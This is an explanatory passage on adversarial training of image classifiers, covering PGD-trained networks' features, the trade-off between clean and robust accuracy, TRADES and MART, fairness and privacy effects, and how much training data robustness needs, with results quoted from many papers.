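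When these features were built into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The visible features therefore explain only part of the robustness.

The thresholds may also explain why PGD did so badly against this network under an ℓ2 budget, where an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeded. The gradient is zero for a pixel below the threshold, so PGD has no information that a larger change to that pixel would affect the output. Thresholding suits MNIST far better than colour photographs, where many pixels have intermediate values and no threshold separates object from background.

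### A flatter loss around each image

In networks for photographs, the effect of PGD training is easier to see in the loss than in the weights. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, an attacker can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient. For small budgets, the min-max objective is therefore close to

L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and ε = 8/255, the average absolute gradient must be below about 0.003 to keep the rise in loss under 0.3.

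This formula leaves out curvature, which PGD training also discourages because a multi-step attack finds places within the budget where the loss bends upwards. Tramèr and colleagues had exposed sharp curvature by taking a small random step before FGSM, which made the attack stronger.

Mądry and colleagues ran the same attack on their CIFAR-10 networks. The random step lowered the ordinary wide network's accuracy under FGSM from 32.7% to 25.1%, but raised the PGD-trained wide network's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%. On the narrower networks, it lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6% after ordinary training and raised it from 51.7% to 55.9% after PGD training. Apparently the gradient at the clean image already predicted the PGD-trained networks' loss well, so the random step mostly wasted part of the perturbation budget. The loss was still not fully linear, since 20 steps of PGD lowered the wide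 network's accuracy about 10 points further than FGSM did.

### Input gradients that trace the object

PGD training also changes which pixels have large gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted input gradients as images for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with similar classes merged into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for PGD-trained networks they followed the edges and other visible features of the object. The only processing was rescaling and clipping extreme values.

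Their explanation is that people ignore small changes to pixels, and PGD training forces the network to ignore them too. The features that can still change its prediction are then more like the ones people use. They described these experiments as exploratory.

They also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training, raising the ℓ2 budget on the simplified ImageNet from 1 to 40. An ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original images. A PGD-trained network's examples took on visible features of another class, and people could often mistake them for real images of that class. Blending one of these examples with its original image gave a smooth series of plausible images in between, an effect that previously required generative models or manual techniques.

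These pictures are evidence that the gradients are informative. If PGD training had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, following them would not turn one animal into another. But example pictures don't show how closely gradients and robustness are related across many networks.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured that relationship with a score for how well gradients match the structure of an image.

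1. Take an unlabelled image and compute the input gradient of the loss, using the network's own prediction as the label.
2. Replace the gradient's entries with their signs, in some settings dropping the smallest entries.
3. Smooth both the image and the map of signs, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Measure how far the two sets of edges, A and B, overlap, for example with 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

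Researchers scored 38 classifiers and vision-language models using ten photographs of faces or places. Within groups of comparable models, the scores ranked 83.7% of pairs in the same order as accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was about 96% for classifiers ranked by ℓ2 robustness and 87% for ℓ∞. Shuffling the positions of the gradient entries without changing their values lowered overall agreement to 62.1%, so much of the information about robustness lies in where the large gradients are.

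The score can't replace an attack. PGD ranked one vision-language model as the most robust of seven, while the score usually put it fifth. The score was also less reliable for some transformer networks, whose gradients break up into patches. It also depends heavily on settings such as the amount of smoothing. When the researchers used the known PGD ranking to choose the best of 4,608 combinations, agreement rose to 97.8%, but that ranking wouldn't be available in advance. They recommend the score as a quick first check before a full attack. Scoring 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for a single large network.

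### Robust and non-robust features

A widely discussed explanation for these differences is that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Tsipras and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. The first input value equals y 95% of the time. Each of the other d values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

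With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of each weak value matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But their average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will use it.

An attacker with ε = 0.08 can shift every weak value by 0.08 towards the wrong label. Their average then has mean −0.04y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The first value is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign, which still matches the label 95% of the time.

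For this kind of task, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier trained on clean examples has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training the classifier on worst-case examples makes it rely on the first value, which raises robust accuracy to 95% but lowers clean accuracy to 95%.

A similar pattern appeared in a linear classifier trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

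Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general account. A feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of +1 and −1, it is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation remains at least γ under the worst allowed perturbation:

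E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

In the artificial task, an attack with ε = 0.08 lowers the usefulness of the first value from 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 to 0.82, and that of each weak value from 0.04 to −0.04. A useful, non-robust feature is useful on clean inputs but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

On this account, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people don't notice. This would also explain why attacks transfer, because networks trained on the same data learn many of the same non-robust features.

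### Two experiments with altered training data

Ilyas and colleagues tested the account by changing the training data and then training new networks in the ordinary way.

For the first experiment, they built a "robust" dataset using a PGD-trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the training image, and gave it the training image's label. The new image then contained the features the PGD-trained network used and little else related to the label. Networks trained on this dataset without attacks had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. Some of the robustness that normally comes from adversarial training can therefore come from the data.

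The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image with a targeted attack on an ordinary network, then labelled the image with the target class. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" was labelled "cat". The dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but new networks trained on it could classify clean, correctly labelled test images.

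They made two versions of this dataset. In one, they chose the target class at random, so the visible object gave no information about the label. In the other, each class always had the same target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would call real dogs cats and do badly on the test. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out in its review of the experiment, the networks still generalised to the original test data, so they must have learned from the perturbations.

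The second experiment is stronger evidence than the gradient pictures because it shows that some adversarial perturbations contain information that helps classify unaltered images, though it doesn't show that all of them do.

### Objections to the features account

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. A network trained on them learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

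Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had shown non-robust features to be a cause of vulnerability, without ruling out others. They argued that as long as useful non-robust features exist, networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages using them. This answers Nakkiran's objection, but it makes the account narrower than the paper's title suggests. Researchers don't yet know how many adversarial examples arise from non-robust features and how many are bugs, and the answer may differ between networks.

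*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They help networks that learn from labels, but are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The paper also reports that networks trained in the ordinary way on robust features are largely non-robust under AutoAttack. If so, changing the dataset is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

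### Coarse structure and shape

Other researchers have looked for a simple description of the features that PGD-trained networks use. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, removed detail from images with singular value decomposition. This method writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers:

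A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The patterns are ordered by importance, from the largest σ to the smallest. Keeping only the first k patterns gives a rank-k image, which is blurry when k is small. The researchers made images of every rank up to the full 224 from each of 1,000 ImageNet test images and fed them to 50-layer networks.

The ordinary network's accuracy rose sharply as image rank increased from 50 to 100, although the researchers saw no meaningful content added in this range. The accuracy of a network trained adversarially at ε = 4/255 rose at much lower ranks. This network was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on low-rank images, but less accurate on full images.

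The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and in networks trained with other ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, with only minor differences. Jere and colleagues also report that networks trained only on the high-rank part of images still generalise to normal test images. This fits the features account, since these networks also learned from patterns that people can't perceive.

Low-rank images keep broad outlines and lose fine texture, so these results suggest that PGD-trained networks rely more on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested this more directly in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. They altered images to remove texture while keeping shape, or to break up shape while keeping local texture. Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when texture was removed, and more when shape was broken up.

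### Inverting and reusing the representations

The last hidden layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tried to reverse this process by starting from noise or an unrelated picture and adjusting its pixels until its representation matched that of a chosen image. The result looked similar to the chosen image when they used a PGD-trained network, but usually looked nothing like it when they used an ordinary network, even though the representations were nearly equal. Increasing a single number in a PGD-trained network's representation also added recognisable features to an image, which makes such networks useful for editing and generating pictures.

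Robust representations can also help with new tasks. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and adapt it to a smaller one. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks often did better than ordinary ones after adaptation, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. The best perturbation budget ε varied with the new dataset, and the most robust network did not always transfer best. A larger ε removes more brittle features but also more of the information that helps tell classes apart.

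### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found that PGD-trained networks are poor at noticing when an image belongs to none of their classes, even though they rely on visible features. They compared 56 ImageNet networks with the same 50-layer architecture but different training, including a series of PGD-trained networks with increasing budgets. They applied 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images to each network, using eight test datasets.

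The table gives the average detection score for some of the PGD-trained networks. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3 |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3 |
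| 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6 |

A very small budget did little harm, but at 8/255 the score fell by 18 points. Clean accuracy also fell, which may explain part of the drop, since detectors often mistake misclassified images for unfamiliar ones. But Krumpl and colleagues found a similar relationship between accuracy and detection among correctly classified images alone, so misclassification can't be the whole explanation.

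Adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits. This matters most for detectors that use the network's confidence, since a PGD-trained network has lower confidence even on images like those it was trained on. Detectors that measure distances between representations were less affected. Most detectors were developed on ordinary networks, so anyone who combines one with PGD training should test the two together.

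### Attack steps and choice of target

These studies provide much more evidence about the size of the budget than about the other settings of the training attack. None of the work above on filters, input gradients, image rank or unfamiliar inputs compared networks trained with different numbers of PGD steps, or networks trained on targeted and non-targeted examples. Random targets produce weaker adversarial examples, so training with them might affect what the network learns in a similar way to a smaller ε, but this is a guess.

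Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, measured how far a PGD attack moves the hidden features of networks trained with single-step adversarial training. They defined a feature's distortion as (z − z*)², where z is its normalised value on the clean image and z* is its normalised value on the attacked one.

FGSM training reduced these distortions compared with ordinary training, but they remained large. On MNIST, the FGSM-trained network was 94.9% accurate under FGSM and 6.1% accurate under 20-step PGD. Adding a penalty on the distortions to FGSM training raised accuracy under PGD to 91.7%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 10.4% to 34.4%.

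A network can therefore resist FGSM even when a stronger attack easily disturbs its hidden features, as one would expect when one-step training masks gradients. The researchers thought that training on PGD examples would make the features more stable, but they did not test this.

### Privacy

Features that people can recognise may also reveal more about the training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier's weights tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) compared this leakage with robustness to adversarial examples. It measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person.

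Several existing privacy defences made classifiers less robust. On one dataset of faces, an undefended network had 88.2% leakage and 89.9% robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step. A defence based on transfer learning cut leakage to 19.0% and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.8% to 91.1%, but robust accuracy fell to zero.

A statistical model using clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small perturbation budgets explained 93% to 95% of the variation in leakage across 18 networks, with and without defences of this general type. Four predictors can fit 18 networks quite closely by chance, so this result alone would be weak evidence. The relationship also did not hold for defences that disrupt the gradients the inversion attack needs.

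Torp and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed the features directly. They trained networks to minimise

L(x, y) + λ · min over δ in S of L(x + δ, y′)

where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong label. The second term perturbs an image towards y′ and rewards the network for giving that answer. It uses the same idea as the seemingly mislabelled dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, and it is roughly the reverse of PGD training, which would reward the network for keeping the original label. The researchers trained ten face classifiers and chose half of them at random to receive the extra term. It reduced average leakage from 84% to 6.5%.

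Since learning non-robust features reduced leakage, PGD training might increase it. Torp and colleagues suggest that robust networks may be inherently worse for privacy. However, they did not test a PGD-trained network, and every network they compared had zero robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. Their experiments therefore leave open how much more a PGD-trained face classifier would leak.

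## The loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs

PGD training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Most inputs to a deployed classifier are clean, so the lower accuracy affects its users all the time, while they benefit from the training only when someone attacks.

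### The size of the loss

Papers on robust training rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives their mean loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to three baselines.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary network |
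|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The best ordinary networks often differ in architecture from the robust ones, so the last column combines the effects of training and architecture. To separate the two, *VanillaBench* matches each robust network with the published clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. No such figure existed for 94 of the 184 matches, so it uses a related architecture instead. For example, many of the strongest defences use WideResNet-70-16, but their baseline is the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

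These stand-ins make little difference to the average on CIFAR-10, but they seem to have inflated it on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, supposedly 20.21 points below its baseline. That puts the baseline at 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. 13.96 points is therefore more trustworthy than 17.47, although it comes from only ten networks.

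About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on additional data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and hid part of the accuracy loss caused by adversarial training.

Across the leaderboard, more robust networks are often also more accurate on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 networks. The trade-off is easier to see when only the training attack changes. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with different ℓ∞ budgets, using either PGD examples alone or batches that were half clean images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the training budget.

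| Budget | PGD examples only | Half clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% / 69.92% | 90.13% / 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% / 57.79% | 88.27% / 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% / 41.93% | 84.72% / 37.56% |

With ordinary training, the same architecture was 92.20% accurate on clean images. Adversarial training reduced this by under 3 points at the smallest perturbation budget and by almost 13 at the largest. At 8/255, adding clean images to the training data raised clean accuracy by about 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by about 4.

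### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss may be unavoidable. In their artificial task, a classifier can rely on either one strong feature or the average of 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. The average is almost always right on clean inputs but almost always wrong under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two kinds of evidence and do well on both clean and attacked inputs, because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class.

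Some clean inputs with the label −1 have the wrong strong value, +1. With the numbers used earlier, their weak values average about −0.04. If an attacker takes an input with the label +1 and the correct strong value, +1, and lowers each weak value by 0.08, its weak values also average about −0.04. No classifier can tell these two kinds of input apart, even though their labels are opposite. Across both labels, the first kind makes up 5% of clean data, and the attacker can produce the second kind from the other 95%.

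A classifier with a clean error rate of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most

(0.95 / 0.05) · δ = 19δ

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes a classification task in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An attacker can reverse the weak correlations with small perturbations. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs from this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and at 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. More data or a better network would not raise these limits, because they follow from the distribution of the data.

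*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates from one strip of width ε to the next. A perfect classifier gets every clean input right, but an attacker can always push an input into the next strip, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, whether or not anyone attacks.

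### Whether real images are like this

In the example with strips, the classes touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes come this close in real image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image from a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value. The table shows the smallest distances in brightness steps (out of 255), leaving out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet with merged classes.

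| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test image and a training image | Budget (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. This remains true for MNIST at its usual budget of 0.3 (76.5 steps) and for Restricted ImageNet at 4/255.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances would give an r of about 27/255, more than three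 times the usual budget.

However, constructing this classifier requires knowing every possible image of every class, so the proof does not show how to train one. The measurements also cover only the images in each dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that nearly identical images from different classes must be rare, since the datasets contain so few.

Another weakness of the separation test is that the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass it, although no classifier for that task can be both accurate and robust. Any two inputs in the task differ in 10,000 noisy values, and the largest of these differences is typically above 5, while twice the perturbation budget is only 0.16. Even a large sample would therefore look well separated. Yang and colleagues correctly objected that the full distribution is not separated, because normally distributed noise has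 no upper limit, but nobody can see this from a sample. The measurements are therefore good evidence against touching strips but weak evidence against a conflict over many faint patterns.

Another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people already are, since small perturbations don't change what they see. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, the last few points of clean accuracy may depend on patterns that a robust network has to give up.

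### How limited data can cause a loss

Training may fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when one exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that ordinary and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks both reach 100% accuracy on clean training images, and that the PGD-trained network also reaches 100% on attacked training images. The PGD-trained network is therefore flexible enough to fit both kinds of training image, and the loss of accuracy appears only on new images.

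"Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization" shows how accuracy on unperturbed inputs can fall, using a problem in which the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Nearly all the inputs are already whole numbers, and the attacker can shift them slightly without changing the correct output. Ordinary training only has to fit the whole numbers, and a straight line can do this well even with few examples. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay constant around each example, so it has to learn a staircase, which takes more examples.

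With 40 training examples, many steps are missing and the staircase predicts badly. With 25,000, every step is present and the adversarially trained model does better than the ordinary one. Bad optimisation cannot explain the disadvantage with few examples, because the training loss is convex and so has no poor local minima. In a version of the problem where the correct output was the same everywhere, robustness did not require a more complicated function, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

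Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the same effect in linear regression, where extra examples with correct answers can make predictions worse. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 0. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the usual rule is to choose the smallest, which is (0, 0, 0). If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

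The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5. If new inputs vary with variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the average squared error on them rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The extra example increases this error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. The correct weights fit the data both with and without the extra example, but the training rule favours small weights, and there are too few examples to rule out the wrong ones.

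Both examples show that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise even when the two goals do not conflict. The evidence that this happens in image classifiers is less direct. In the 2019 paper, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the CIFAR-10 training set grew, which suggests that the gap would close with enough data.

By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when the training set was large. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such reversal on MNIST and attributed the difference to how the networks were initialised. Neither group could follow its CIFAR-10 trend beyond the full training set, so the idea that the gap would disappear with more data is an extrapolation. In practice, adding data does raise both clean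 and robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy is closely related to how well networks generalize to new images. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network was 6 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, while their PGD-trained network was 16 points less accurate. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD.

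| Dataset and training | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.85% / 2.66% | 96.66% / 1.52% |
| SVHN, PGD | 91.68% / 54.17% | 93.05% / 57.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81% / 0.00% | 93.87% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.51% / 43.51% | 85.20% / 43.07% |

On SVHN, dropout improved the PGD-trained network's accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, so at least some of the original loss was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network was still almost 9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained one.

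### TRADES and MART

Whatever causes the trade-off, developers may want to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this purpose. They start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across a decision boundary. In the earlier example, the network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those 90, so the clean error is 10% and the boundary error is 40%.

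Neither error can guide training directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss:

L(x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. In the second, f gives the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. It doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

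The constant β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the clean loss. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on a clean image, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the worst perturbation. If the first class is correct, the clean loss is about 0.4. The divergence is only about 0.06, but with β = 6 it adds nearly 0.4 to the total. Standard adversarial training would use only the loss on the perturbed image, which is about 0.7.

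TRADES also searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output, whereas standard PGD training searches for the one that gives the highest loss on the correct label. At the clean image, the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is zero and so is its gradient, so PGD would have no direction to follow. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

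Zhang and colleagues varied β for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and tested it with 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each further gain in robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, clean accuracy fell by just 0.25 points over the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

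In the original TRADES paper, a wide network trained with the method at β = 6 reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The advantage was much smaller when Gowal and colleagues trained networks with both methods in the same way, kept the weights with the highest validation accuracy under PGD, and tested them with a stronger set of attacks.

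| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% |

TRADES gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy. Over ten runs of standard adversarial training, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 for clean accuracy, so the gain is clearer than the loss. With extra unlabelled images, TRADES was again slightly more robust and less accurate on clean images. TRADES mostly lets developers control the trade-off and does little to remove it.

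MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, treats training images that the network misclassifies differently from those it classifies correctly. In this comparison, MART was as robust as TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 2 points lower. Weak attacks can make MART networks look more robust than they are.

### Combining robust and ordinary classifiers

A different approach is to run a robust network and an ordinary one side by side and combine their outputs. The simplest version averages their probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. An attacker may control the ordinary network's output completely, but its weight limits the damage. Suppose the robust network puts the correct class ahead of every other class by at least g, whatever the perturbation. The combined prediction then stays correct if

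α · g > 1 − α

With α = 0.6, the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.67 to determine the answer regardless of the ordinary network's output. On clean images where the robust network has a small lead or is narrowly wrong, the ordinary network can determine the answer. The method therefore works best if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

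MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines an ordinary network and a robust one using a nonlinear formula and needs no further training. In *VanillaBench*, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.23%, the closest of any robust entry under the ℓ∞ budget to the best ordinary network's 99.50%. However, every image has to go through both networks.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the trade-off to the network's last layer, which usually scores each class with a weighted sum of the image's features. Wang compares it with a layer that measures the Euclidean distance from the features to a typical example of each class. The usual layer reacts more strongly to small changes in the features, which helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker.

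Wang's hybrid uses the predictions of the usual layer to adjust the typical examples, then classifies by distance. Wang reports that it makes existing adversarially trained networks more robust. Part of the hybrid is a hard choice between classes, which makes its gradients unreliable, so Wang also attacked it with examples computed on several substitute networks.

### Differences between classes

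An average loss of 7.6 points across ten classes could mean that every class loses about that much, or that two classes lose 30 points each and the other eight lose 2 each. *VanillaBench* reports only averages, so its results can't distinguish these cases. Yang and colleagues warn that a network could fail badly on a rare class with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research in which both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks differed markedly between classes. It reports that adjusting class weights in the training loss, an obvious way to help the weaker classes, lowered overall performance. Developers who use PGD training should therefore check accuracy for each class separately, especially where some mistakes matter more than others.

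*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial training widened differences between classes and made predictions less fair between groups of people on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Rivas and Frank ran their own experiments on the same data with logistic regression and a small neural network. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours.

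On clean data, the ordinary neural network predicted a high income for men 18.6 percentage points more often than for women. PGD training left this gap almost unchanged, at 18.3 points, but kept the attack from widening it much. Under attack, the gap grew to 24.2 points for the ordinary network and 18.9 points for the PGD-trained one.

The results for people who actually had high incomes were less clear. The logistic regression model correctly classified more of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women, and PGD training increased this difference from 12.2 to 17.3 points on clean data. But the figures varied by more than 4 points between the three runs, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

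Rivas and Frank then limited the gap in predictions during PGD training. At a middle setting, the limit cut the neural network's gap on clean data to 10.0 points but lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) from 77.5% to 74.3%. It also reversed the other difference, so the network now recognised a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

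## Training data, model size and compute

A PGD-trained network can withstand nearly every attack on its training images and still misclassify about half of the attacked images it has not seen before. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a wide CIFAR-10 network ended training with 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it generalised much better to clean images than to attacked ones. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy on test digits, only slightly below its robust accuracy on training digits.

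### How many examples robustness can need

Schmidt and colleagues used a simple model to ask whether a shortage of data could cause such a gap. Each input has d values and a label of +1 or −1. Each value is a class average plus normally distributed noise, and the average has opposite signs for the two classes.

Suppose each example has 10,000 values, the class averages are all +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single example (x, y) can use w = y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. Each value is only weakly related to the label, but the weighted sum of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time, so one example is enough for high clean accuracy.

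The same classifier is not robust, because its weights also contain the noise from that one example. The average absolute weight is about 4, although the useful part of each weight is only 1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 10,200. The typical score is only 10,000, so under attack the classifier does no better than guessing. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time under attack.

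Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once their number reaches a constant times

ε² · √d

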